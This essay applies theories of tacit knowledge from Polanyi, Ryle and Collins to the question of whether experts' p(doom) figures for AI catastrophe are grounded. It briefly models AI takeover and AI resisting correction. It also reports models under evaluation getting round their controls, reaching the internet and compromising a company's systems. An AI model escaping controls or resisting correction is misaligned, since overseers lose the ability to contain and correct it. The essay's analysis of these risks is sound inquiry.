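# Tacit knowledge and the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe

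## What would count as grounds for a probability of something that has never happened

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that its holder has not stated or cannot state. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to state the rule she steers by, and a native speaker hears that a sentence is wrong without knowing any grammar. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and the sociologist Harry Collins described different kinds of it. Researchers and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, which people in the field call p(doom). Some of them cannot state their grounds for the number they give. They might still have grounds, depending on what kind of knowledge they hold and whether that kind can yield a probability for an event that nobody has seen.

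An engineer who has worked on AI systems for ten years might put the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe at "about 15%". When a friend asks why she does not say 5% or 40%, she mentions things she has seen the systems do, the companies' haste and the views of some colleagues whose judgment she trusts. She concedes that she can't derive 15% from these reasons, but she would still refuse to say 1%.

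Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has taken much the same position in public. He said on the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem an unreasonable estimate, as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reported. In the same interview, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1% and said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. He has also told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making "a wild guess", and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) printed that remark beside his own figure of 10–20%. These statements can be consistent, because a person may have no way to derive a figure and still be confident that some figures are too low.

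A probability also needs a defined event, and speakers often leave the event vague. Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that many experts give no time period. The event and period attached to Hinton's figure have also varied. Newsnight asked him about everyone dying within ten years. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese report of his interview with the Guardian, attaches 10–20% to extinction over the coming decades, while NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* attaches the same range to catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm must be at least as probable as extinction, and is probably much more probable. Some of the variation may come from the reporters' wording.

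### Credence, calibration, reference class, likelihood ratio

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.15 in rain tomorrow is as confident of rain as of drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 15 red balls and 85 white ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* suggests treating the interpretations of probability as analyses of several different concepts. Credence falls under one of these concepts. It describes a person's state of mind, whereas a frequency describes a run of cases. The engineer's 15% is a credence, so it describes her confidence, and inferring anything about AI from it takes a further step.

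A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance occur. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and progress in AI provides some. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best model's score, by June 2022, on a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH. They expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Grey and Segerie report that the result was 50.3%. A year later, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, close to the middle. Such feedback at least lets forecasters find out how well they are doing. Human extinction offers none, because it can happen at most once and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. In *The Economics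 of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) pass on a related warning that users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast for points, can safely predict that humanity will survive, because points will not matter if everybody dies.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, even with no information about any particular day.

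A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a frequency for a new case. An insurer prices a 40-year-old driver's policy from the accidents of other 40-year-old drivers. But the driver also belongs to the classes of people with fast cars and people with small children, which have other accident rates. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, describes this difficulty for his own lifespan. Intuitively, all the relevant evidence fixes the right class, but it is unclear what counts as relevant without an appeal to probabilities. The candidate classes for an AI catastrophe differ widely. No new technology has so far exterminated its makers, but many species have gone extinct after a more capable species arrived. A person needs a view about what AI is before they can choose between those classes.

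A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a rash appears in 80% of people who have some disease and in 8% of people who do not, the ratio is 10. The ratio multiplies the odds:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before it}$$

A credence of 15% corresponds to odds of 3 to 17. To get there, someone who started at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, needs evidence that, taken together, is about 3.4 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. Someone who started at 1% needs evidence about 17 times as probable. Someone who started at 50% needs evidence nearly six times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. So the engineer's listeners cannot tell from the number whether what she has seen alarmed or reassured her.

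### What "grounded" can mean

A friend who asks the engineer whether her 15% is grounded might want to know whether she means it. In this sense, a number is grounded if the person who gives it is disposed to bet at those odds. She would pay up to 15 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, and would sell the ticket for anything more. Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so evidence of the disposition has to come from other choices, such as where she works and what she would give up to lower the risk. Such choices are hard to interpret. Growiec and Prettner observe that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, have mentioned figures of about 10–25% and kept building. They may not quite believe the figures, or each may think that others would build the systems anyway. Sometimes a speaker does not offer the number as a credence at all.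 DoNews reports that Hinton told the Guardian he was not predicting anything, that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, and that he gives a figure to convey that the risk is serious.

The friend might instead want to know whether the number depends on anything that bears on the event. A thermometer reading depends on the temperature, since it would have been lower in a colder room. A stopped clock's reading does not depend on the time, even when it happens to be right. For the engineer, the test is whether she would have given a lower number if AI were safer. Her sincerity does not settle this, because she would bet at 15% just as readily if she had got the figure from friends who heard it on a podcast.

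Or the friend might be asking whether he has reason to rely on her figure. Much of Hinton's quarrel with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, is about this. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Huang said of the 10% figure, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar complaint about such figures in general. Hinton answered that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed, and that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid development. His first point also applies to Huang's own estimate that the chance of extinction by 2030 is virtually nothing. Neither figure has a method behind it, so a listener who does not already side with one of them has no basis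 for choosing between them.

A number can be grounded in one of these senses but not another. A trader with a real feel for a market may have credences that change with the facts, even though no outsider can tell his skill from luck. A clerk who reads out a death rate from a well-tested table gives her customers good reason to rely on it, even if she privately doubts it and would never bet on it.

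### Degrees of being unprecedented

An unprecedented event is a type of event that has never occurred, so nobody has seen its outcome or been scored on predicting it. People know much more about some unprecedented events than about others.

No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but physicists know how one would. The energy of an impact depends on the asteroid's mass and speed, and the laws governing its orbit have been known for centuries. Small impacts are common enough to count. In 1908 an object from space flattened a forest in Siberia, and in 2013 one about 20 metres across broke windows and injured more than a thousand people around the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The Moon's craters record much larger impacts. Since large impacts differ from small ones mainly in size, astronomers can fit a curve to the frequencies of small impacts, extend it to large ones, and check it against telescope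 counts of big asteroids. The curve may be somewhat wrong, but astronomers who disagree about it will usually agree on which observations would help.

A nuclear war between great powers is a harder case. The bombings of 1945 and later weapons tests leave little doubt about what the explosions would do, but nobody has a frequency for the decisions that would start such a war.

With AI, researchers dispute the mechanism itself. Axios describes two broad paths to catastrophe, one in which people turn very powerful AI into a weapon and one in which they lose control of it. Growiec and Prettner divide the loss of control into steps. They write $p_1$ for the probability that transformative AI (AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans) arrives within some period, $p_2$ for the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions, $p_3$ for the probability that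 its goals conflict with human flourishing, and $p_4$ for the probability that an AI with good goals at the start resists correction when those goals later go wrong. Then

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \left[\, p_3 + (1 - p_3)\, p_4 \,\right]$$

They find no historical precedents or close analogies from which to infer the four values, and they know of no one who has asked experts for them. So they make up values to match well-known totals. Setting all four to 0.5 gives 19%. Setting them to 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 gives 20%. Setting them to 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives the engineer's 15%. These similar totals come from very different beliefs. With the values that give 20%, an AI takeover is unlikely but would end in doom about 65% of the time. With those that give 15%, a takeover is very likely but would end in doom about 19% of the time.

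Some experts would not accept the steps at all. Growiec and Prettner cite Field (2025), who found two camps among AI experts, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Experts in the first camp have little reason to grant that a takeover could happen, whatever the other three values are.

Counting small AI accidents, as astronomers count small impacts, would help estimate the probability of a catastrophe only if the accidents and the catastrophe lie on one scale, as small and large asteroids do. According to OpenAI, models under evaluation in July 2026 got round their controls, reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton told NDTV that what such agents can already do is "a stark warning", NDTV Profit reports. People who see AI as an agent will tend to put such incidents on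 the same scale as a catastrophe, while people who see it as a tool will tend to blame poor security. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged present systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios. The catastrophe would therefore need abilities that the incidents did not involve, and people disagree about how far away those abilities are.

### Four questions about tacit knowledge

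Suppose the engineer knows something she cannot put into words. How much that knowledge could support her 15% estimate depends on its subject, how it was formed, its magnitude and how it is identified. A more ordinary example is a dam inspector who has a bad feeling about a dam that has never failed.

Tacit knowledge may be about the event itself or about something that bears on it. The inspector may feel that the dam is going to collapse, but she has more likely noticed something about how water seeps through it, and someone still has to work out what the seepage means for a collapse. The engineer has spent her ten years with existing systems. Perhaps she has learned how readily they acquire goals that nobody intended, which bears on $p_3$ and hardly at all on $p_1$. That could matter a lot, because if $p_3$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the other values behind the 15% stay the same, the total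 rises to 37%. But she would still need to get the other values from somewhere else.

One test of tacit knowledge is whether it was shaped by anything that varies with the event's probability. An inspector who has walked over many dams, some of which later leaked, could have learned to feel uneasy at weak ones. If her unease comes from a film about a flood, she would feel it at a sound dam too. An engineer's probability of an AI catastrophe may reflect the behaviour of the systems, colleagues' worries, the news and a good deal of science fiction, and it matters which of these would have been different if AI were safer. Parts of one estimate may also have different origins. If someone chose a starting figure by feel and has moved it a few points with each piece of news since, the adjustments may depend on what happens in the world while the starting figure does not.

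Another test is whether the knowledge indicates the size of a probability or only its direction. The inspector may be sure that the dam is in worse shape than last year and have no idea whether its chance of failing is one in fifty or one in five thousand. Hinton claims slightly more than a direction when he rules out 1%, since that sets a floor. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any guess at p(doom) a wild one, yet Axios quotes him as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is a ranking without a number. Turning either remark into a figure such as 15% would require information that the remark does not contain.

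Identification is the question of whether others can tell, before the event, who has the knowledge. The dam's owner can use old inspection reports to distinguish an inspector who is uneasy about this dam from one who is uneasy about every dam. Published figures for AI doom run from near zero to 99.99%, so most of the people who give them must be far off for any one event and period. Their listeners can observe how senior, fluent and confident they are, but would need to know whether any of that goes with knowledge of this event. Waiting would not help much. The person who said 1% gave a period without a catastrophe a probability of 99%, and the engineer gave it 85%, so such a period would favour him over her by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.2.

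## Polanyi's tacit knowing and Ryle's knowing-how

The engineer might defend her 15% by saying that anyone who had worked with AI systems for ten years would be as uneasy as she is. She could mean that she perceives something about the systems, as a doctor perceives that a patient is ill. Or she could mean that she has become good at something, such as guessing what a system will do next. Michael Polanyi modelled tacit knowing on perception, while Gilbert Ryle was interested in what people do well. A perception and a competence would support a probability in different ways, but writers sometimes use one name for both. McIntyre's *The Critique of Scientism*, for example, applies "tacit knowledge" to Ryle's knowing-how.

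### Attending from clues to a whole

Anyone can repeat Polanyi's simplest demonstration with a pinhole in a sheet of paper. Someone who moves her finger back and forth while looking at it through the hole sees it swell as it comes nearer. Without the paper, the finger seems to keep its size. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) attributes the difference to the paper hiding things at the edge of her visual field, which had been helping her to see one solid object at changing distances although she was not looking at them. Her eye muscles and the balance organs in her inner ear also help, in ways she cannot experience at all.

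Polanyi calls her awareness of the finger focal and her awareness of the clues subsidiary. She attends *from* the clues *to* the finger, which is what they jointly mean to her. Tacit knowing is this act of integrating clues. A person can be conscious of a subsidiary clue. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi mentions a skier who is intensely aware of every part of his body as he races downhill but could not state the principles by which he keeps his balance.

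People recognise faces in the same way. Most of us could pick out a friend among thousands of strangers, but any description we gave of him would fit millions of other people. The British police of Polanyi's day kept slides of 550 facial features, which a witness could combine into a likeness of a suspect, but the likeness was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, he hesitated. He recognised Gold only after seeing a film of him walking about.

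Polanyi thinks that skills have this structure as well. A swimmer relies on many small movements in order to stay afloat, and she knows how to make them without being able to say what they are. (Collins later divided up what Polanyi treats here as one thing.)

Polanyi used an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary as an observed case of people acquiring tacit knowledge. The experimenters briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they could not identify the syllables when asked. According to Polanyi, the psychologist Eriksen disputed the result in 1956 and accepted it in 1960. If the result is right, the subjects had learned a fact that they could not state. But they learned it by receiving shocks, so they could not have learned in this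 way which syllable would precede a shock that had never occurred.

### Why the clues lose their meaning

If a person says "table" twenty times while listening to the sound and watching her lips move, the word stops meaning anything to her. A pianist who starts to watch his fingers may have to stop playing. When someone first uses a stick to feel his way in the dark, he feels it jerk against his palm. With practice, he feels its tip touching the wall. If he turns his attention back to his palm, he feels the jerks again and no longer feels the wall.

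Polanyi gives a logical reason for this. He defines a clue's meaning as its bearing on the whole to which it contributes. Someone who is relying on a clue to attend to something else cannot also attend exclusively to the clue itself. So when she attends to the clue in itself, it stops functioning as a clue.

This may happen to the engineer when her friend asks for her reasons. She mentions a model's answer that seemed a little too eager and a test result that was better than it should have been. Said aloud, these sound trivial. Her friend can't tell from the list whether they were trivial all along, or whether they meant a good deal together and lost that meaning when she listed them one at a time.

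Probability theory leaves room for clues that are worthless singly and strong together. Suppose a machine has five warning lamps, and each lamp shines half the time whether or not the machine has a fault. In a sound machine the lamps go on and off independently, while in a faulty one they all go on and off together. A single lit lamp has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence at all. But all five shine together half the time in a faulty machine and only one time in 32 in a sound one:

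$$\frac{P(\text{all five lit} \mid \text{fault})}{P(\text{all five lit} \mid \text{no fault})} = \frac{1/2}{1/32} = 16$$

An operator who had spent years with such machines might see at a glance that something was wrong. If her manager made her report on each lamp in turn, none of her reports would be alarming. But once somebody noticed the pattern, they could describe it in one sentence. Clues that work only jointly can be hard, but not impossible, to put into words.

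### The bicycle rule

Polanyi's best-known example concerns a cyclist who begins to tip over. To stay up, she must steer into a curve towards the side on which she is falling. If $\alpha$ is the angle by which she is out of balance and $v$ is her speed, the radius $r$ of the curve should satisfy

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

Elementary mechanics gives the missing constant. For small angles, the radius is $v^2/(g\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is in radians and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second and leaning by a tenth of a radian, or nearly six degrees, needs a turning radius of roughly 25 metres. At half that speed, with the same lean, she needs roughly 6 metres.

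A learner who memorises this rule will still fall off. She would constantly have to know her speed and angle, do the division and steer accordingly, and by then the angle would have changed. Calculating faster would not help much, because she does not know what a 25-metre curve feels like in her arms and hips. Someone could give her further rules relating the radius to the angle of the handlebars and the handlebars to her muscles, but she would have to apply those too, all while attending to her own tilt instead of the road. Polanyi concludes that the rule is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly". Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has borrowed the example to explain why forecasters need practice.

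The cyclist example shows that a correct description of a performance may be useless for producing it. It does not show that nobody can describe what the cyclist does, since the formula describes much of it. Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, follows the educational theorist Georg Hans Neuweg in distinguishing a weak and a strong concept of tacit knowing. On the weak concept, the knower cannot state what she knows, but an observer may be able to. On the strong concept, nobody could ever state it. The cyclist is an example of the weak concept, but Malik reads Polanyi as holding the strong one.

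The engineer's listeners are also in a different position from the learner. The formula does not help the learner ride, but a spectator who knew the cyclist's speed and angle could use it to predict her path, even if he had never ridden a bicycle. Similarly, people who hear the engineer's 15% do not need to be able to judge as she does. They need to know what her judgments indicate, and someone without her skill could in principle work that out and write it down. So even if she is right that she could never teach them what she knows, it does not follow that they must take her word for it.

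### How far explicit inference can replace tacit knowing

Polanyi holds that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, because nobody can use an explicit statement without understanding it and applying it to something. A person who has never seen a car can memorize a driving manual, but he still has to find the pedals, and he gradually pays less attention to the text as he learns to drive. Malik makes a related argument about words. Making a sentence fully explicit would require explaining each word in it, but the explanation would use more words, which would need explaining in turn. At some point the speaker has to rely on words that he and the listener understand without explanation.

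This is plausible, but it doesn't support the engineer's number. A clerk who reads a death rate from an actuary's table also relies on a tacit grasp of what the figures mean. If every number depends on tacit knowledge, that dependence is no reason to prefer one number to another. The engineer needs the narrower claim that she has clues, which she can't put into words, to something other people have missed.

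In the 1962 paper, Polanyi also concedes that people can make their knowing less tacit by attending to its particulars, and that to this extent they replace tacit knowing with explicit inference. For example, motion studies identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, which is useful in training, and medical textbooks list the typical symptoms of diseases. Analyzing a face or a performance into its parts may spoil it for a while, but Polanyi thinks it deepens a person's understanding if she then puts the parts back together.

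Polanyi does not think anyone could completely replace tacit knowledge with an explicit account, which would have to specify all the clues and how they combine. He says motion studies always leave something out, because someone who has learned every part of a skill still has to discover the knack of coordinating the parts. Analysis yields maxims, which take skill to apply.

Some of Polanyi's support for this limit is weak. He writes that completely formalising tacit knowing would turn the arts into mathematically prescribed operations and so destroy them as art. That would be a reason to regret the formalisation, but it has no bearing on whether it is possible. Software now recognises faces, which Polanyi took to be a central case of what people know and cannot tell. Programmers did not achieve this by listing features, so he was right about how hard they are to state. But telling faces apart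 evidently does not depend on a human feel for them.

Preston (2022), in *Gestalt Epistemology*, finds a more basic ambiguity in Polanyi's use of "unspecifiable". Preston argues that when Polanyi calls a clue unspecifiable, he means that the person relying on it cannot specify it at the time, though someone else might be able to, and so might the same person at another time. Preston also objects that Polanyi stretched subsidiary awareness to cover even events in the nerves. Polanyi defended this by saying that he meant only that such an event helps shape what a person is focally aware of, not that the person is aware of it in the usual sense. Preston replies that the word "awareness" has then lost its meaning.

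The definition of "clue" matters for the engineer's estimate. If anything that shapes a judgment counts as a clue, then the clues to her 15% include a film about killer robots and a bad night's sleep. Polanyi's theory describes how influences merge into a single impression, but it provides no way to separate the influences that depend on how safe AI is from those that don't.

It is also unclear how often people lack access to their clues. Polanyi claims that he can recognise his own raincoat among twenty others while being focally ignorant of how he does it. Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, suggests that Polanyi may be aware of the relevant features and only lack words for them, apart from "how it looks here", said while pointing at a sleeve. Thornton also discusses chick-sexers, who after years of practice can sort more than a thousand day-old chicks an hour into males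 and females with 98% accuracy. They are reputedly unable to explain how, but many learned with the help of diagrams that they later outgrew. An engineer in their position should be able to show a colleague a transcript, point to the place that worries her, and see whether he comes to notice it too.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle lectured on knowing-how to the Aristotelian Society, a philosophical society in London, in November 1945. The published version, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946), argues against the view that a person who acts intelligently first considers a proposition about how to act and then carries it out. On this view, all the intelligence lies in the considering.

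Ryle asks what a clever chess player knows that a stupid one does not. The clever player could teach his opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of, and the opponent could memorise them all. The opponent might still play badly, because he does not think of the right maxim when he needs it or cannot see how it applies.

The regress argument is meant to show that no further supply of propositions would help. One way of setting it out is this:

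1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a proposition about how to do it.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do well or badly. A chess player might call to mind a sound maxim about defence just when she ought to attack.
3. If she considers the wrong maxim, or considers the right one stupidly, her move will not be intelligent. So the considering has to be intelligent too.
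4. By the supposition in step 1, it is intelligent only if she has first considered another proposition, about how to choose and consider maxims.
5. The same goes for considering that proposition, and so on without end. She can never begin.

People do make intelligent moves, so the supposition must be false. Ryle compares it to a world in which people can get money only by borrowing it, so nobody could ever get a loan.

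Ryle makes a similar argument about the gap between considering a maxim and acting on it. If a person needed a second maxim to act on the first, they would need a third to act on the second, and so on. He illustrates this with a story from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as another premise and still does not see it. The teacher can go on adding such premises forever. According to Ryle, the pupil does not know how to reason, and that knowledge consists in being able to move from some truths to others, not in accepting another truth.

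Ryle repeated the regress argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he concluded that knowing-how cannot be defined in terms of knowing-that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes that philosophers still disagree about how exactly to reconstruct the argument. The most obvious objection is to step 1. Someone who leaves a room turns the doorknob because she knows that this opens the door, but she does not stop to consider that fact. If people can act on what they know without first considering it, the regress does not start.

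Ryle foresaw something like this. He mentions opponents who say that the skilful player knows the maxims "implicitly", and he calls this a shuffle. Someone who knows the maxims, implicitly or explicitly, might still be a fool at applying them, he says. The chess example would therefore survive even if the regress argument failed. It seems to me the stronger of the two, though his opponents can answer that the fool lacks some especially practical piece of knowledge.

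### Whether knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that

For half a century most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction without much thought. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggested that many of them may simply have confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it. Then Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued in *Knowing How* that knowing-how is a species of knowing-that. They open with the view they attribute to Ryle, that knowing-how is an ability and knowing-that is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. On their own view, both are relations to a true proposition.

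Their example is Hannah, who knows how to ride a bicycle. According to their account, as quoted in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, she knows how to do this if and only if there is some contextually relevant way *w* such that she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she entertains this proposition "under a practical mode of presentation".

The last clause is needed because Hannah might watch another cyclist and learn that *that* is a way for her to ride, and still fall off as soon as she tried. To know how to ride, she must also think of that way in a practical manner. Stanley and Williamson compare this with thinking about oneself. A man may see on a shop's security screen that someone's bag is open, and do nothing until he realises that the bag is his own. The fact is the same, but he now thinks of it in a way that leads him to act.

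Stanley and Williamson offer some independent support for separating knowledge from ability. They describe a ski instructor who knows how to perform a difficult stunt but cannot perform it herself. If that description is right, knowing how to do something does not require being able to do it, and Ryle's account has a problem.

The main answer to them is that knowing the proposition does not seem to be enough. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, observes that for any proposition, it seems that a person could know it and not know how to do the thing in question. A non-swimmer can know that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. Glick argues that practical modes of presentation do not solve this problem. If a non-swimmer could think of the stroke in the practical manner, he might have all the knowledge that the theory requires and still not know how to swim. If only people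 who can swim are able to think of it in that manner, then the ability explains the know-how and the proposition adds little.

The dispute is still open. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, reports that Stanley and Williamson's proposal was highly contested and that both sides have since produced alternatives to it. The engineer's case does not depend much on which side is right.

### Where Polanyi and Ryle differ

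The two men sometimes sound alike. Ryle says that people look through rules as they look through spectacles, and that someone who keeps looking at his spectacles probably has trouble seeing through them. Polanyi compares a word in use to a telescope. Both deny that a person must recite instructions to herself to act or think well.

Ryle thinks that when someone does a thing well, an outsider could always, in principle, explain why she tends to succeed, though she doesn't need to be able to explain it herself. But Polanyi thinks that any such explanation will always be incomplete.

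Ryle and Polanyi also locate the knowledge differently. For Ryle, a person's intelligence shows in how she performs, and there need be nothing further behind the performance. Polanyi took Ryle to be identifying the mind with its workings, and objected that this is like saying that the word "table" is a table. Preston thinks Polanyi misread Ryle. On Polanyi's view, the workings are clues, and an observer attends from them to the mind. Here, as with the face and the disease, tacit knowing results in knowledge that something is the case. Malik gives another example of tacit knowledge of facts. People took gravity for granted and kept away from cliff edges long before anyone formulated a law of gravity.

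McIntyre prefers Ryle's account because it doesn't need Polanyi's claims about the nature of reality. That is a fair philosophical point in its favour. But Ryle's account is about performance, so it has less to offer someone who wants to know whether a catastrophe is coming.

### What each account could contribute to a probability

If Ryle is right, the engineer's ability is not a premise, because a premise is true or false and an ability, such as knowing how to cook an omelette, is neither. Her ten years of skill therefore have no likelihood ratio, so nobody can put them into the formula for updating odds.

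However, Ryle counts judging among the things people do well or badly. The engineer might be good at judging how likely things are, and her credence might come from this ability rather than from a stock of propositions. The credence would then be as reliable as the ability. She would show that ability by judging well on many questions whose answers later became known, just as a good experimenter shows her skill in her experiments.

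An ability also has limits that its owner may not be able to see. Thornton describes Polynesian navigators who crossed two or three hundred miles of open sea in small canoes, in almost any weather and sometimes after drinking, but could do so only in the seas and winds of their own part of the world. The engineer has practised building and testing systems, and success there would show that she can predict what such systems do under test. Treating her 15% as an exercise of the same ability assumes that judging the fate of civilisation is a similar task, and nothing in her performance so far supports this.

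Facts *about* abilities, unlike the abilities themselves, can serve as premises. If no engineer knows how to keep a very capable system from pursuing goals that nobody intended, a catastrophe is more probable than it would be if all engineers knew how. Anyone can use that fact as evidence, including people who have never written code.

On Stanley and Williamson's view, the engineer's know-how is knowledge of facts, and some of these facts have implications for safety. A burglar who knows how to open a particular safe knows that a certain way of opening it works, so the safe is not burglar-proof. Likewise, if the engineer knows how to get a model past its controls, the controls are not secure. This is relevant to the probability of a catastrophe, but she would still need to know how likely a system is to get past its controls without her, and what would happen if it did.

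She might make the more ambitious claim that she knows how to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. For Stanley and Williamson, this would mean that she knows, of some method, that it is a way to estimate that probability. She can know this only if it is true, so her claim presupposes that the method works. She would know a fact about the method, and would still have to apply it to get a number.

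Polanyi's account helps the engineer more directly. He says a doctor diagnoses the presence of a disease, not just its appearance. Similarly, the engineer might believe, from clues she cannot list, that a system has a goal its makers did not intend. The clues are evidence if she would be less likely to get this impression from a system without such a goal. Her inability to list them does not change this likelihood ratio, but it makes the ratio much harder for anyone else to estimate.

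But the doctor recognises a disease that is already there, whereas an AI catastrophe has not happened yet. Polanyi partly answers this objection, because he thinks tacit knowing can go deeper in stages. We recognise a man, then see what he is doing, then grasp his motives, and what we grasp at one stage becomes a clue at the next. The engineer might go from a model's answers to its goals, and from its goals to what it would do if it had far more power. She has had some chance to correct her impressions of the answers, and perhaps of the goals, but nobody has had a chance to correct an impression of what a model would do with that much power.

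Polanyi's examples also end in recognition rather than a number. Fuchs hesitated over the photographs, so his confidence evidently came in degrees, but hesitation doesn't give a numerical probability such as 15%. (Polanyi did write about probability, and about the judgment of connoisseurs, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958).) Polanyi also doesn't estimate how often tacit knowing gets things right. He describes scientific intuition as "a work-a-day skill for scientific guessing with a chance of guessing right", and in the 1962 paper he sets aside the question of why it succeeds when it does.

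That paper does contain a good example of how it fails. The psychologist Adelbert Ames built a room that looks normal from one viewpoint but is skewed. One corner is much nearer to the viewer than the other and has a much lower ceiling. If a boy stands in the near corner and a man stands in the far one, the boy looks taller than the man.

The near corner's lower ceiling offsets the far corner's greater distance, so both corners look equally high and equally far away. Viewers still see the giant boy after they learn how the trick works.

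In Polanyi's explanation, the viewer relies on a subsidiary awareness of the thousands of rectangular rooms she has been in, most of which she could not recall. He adds that people who have seen fewer such rooms are less susceptible to this kind of illusion. Experience usually makes tacit knowing more accurate, but here it produces the error. The illusion fades if the viewer can tap the walls with a stick for long enough. The engineer's years with earlier systems would likewise shape how a new system looks to her, whether or not it resembled them. Her impression would be equally vivid either way, and she would need a test like the tapping to find out whether it was accurate.

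## Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The engineer may have ordinary reasons for not explaining her 15%. She may have signed a confidentiality agreement, or she may not realize that her friend has never seen a safety test and needs a description of one. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, thinks that understanding tacit knowledge requires considering such reasons. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit.

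### What "explicit" means

Collins summed up his method as "explain 'explicit', then classify tacit", and he spent half of the book explaining "explicit". In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, he recalls that he could find nobody who had tried to work out what explicit knowledge is. He had expected to finish a first draft in four weeks, but the book took two years.

Collins starts from physical objects he calls "strings", which he defines as "bits of stuff inscribed with patterns" (quoted in Thornton, 2013, *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*). A printed page is a string, and so are the sound waves of a spoken sentence. A string means nothing until somebody interprets it. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can pass on through strings, at least to some extent, in the right circumstances.

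Collins lists four ways of making knowledge explicit:

- Elaboration means using a longer string. A recipe that says "fold in the egg whites" may need three more sentences for a beginner.
- Transformation means turning one string into another, as when someone deciphers a coded message.
- Mechanisation means building a machine that does the task.
- Explanation means giving a scientific account of the causes at work.

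Knowledge can be explicit in one of these senses and not in another. For example, Polanyi's formula explains how a cyclist stays upright, but nobody could learn to ride from it.

Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by how hard they are to make explicit. Relational tacit knowledge is the easiest to make explicit, somatic is harder, and collective is the hardest. He adds that all three feel the same to the person who has them and mostly occur together, which is probably why nobody had separated them before, including Collins himself in his earlier writings. Because they feel the same, the engineer cannot find out by introspection why she is unable to explain her number.

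### Relational tacit knowledge

Relational tacit knowledge is, in Collins's words, "tacit for no deep reason". Someone could have explained it but has not, because of how the people involved relate to one another. Collins describes several ways this happens, most of which he had already set out in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001).

People may conceal what they know, as the engineer does if her employer forbids her to discuss a test. They may be able to show something they cannot describe, such as how thick a batter should be. Or listing what they know may take too much work. A warehouse worker may know where ten thousand parts are, but nobody will pay him to write down every location.

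Mismatched assumptions are harder to spot. A difficult experiment has many variables that might matter, and two scientists may pay attention to different ones, so one does not realise what the other needs to hear, and the other does not know what to ask. Finally, a scientist may do something in a particular way without recognising that it matters, and a visitor may pick up the habit without either of them noticing that it is important.

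People can put all this knowledge into words, a bit at a time. According to the blog Commoncog, researchers who study expertise often need weeks or months to draw out what one practitioner knows. But sometimes a recording is enough. The physician Stephen Henry and his colleagues filmed doctors and patients during routine visits and afterwards interviewed them about the films. Henry reports in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* that most of their comments concerned relational knowledge, meaning things they had failed to notice during the visit. Several patients recognised features of their own way of talking for the first time.

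### The laser that nobody could build from a description

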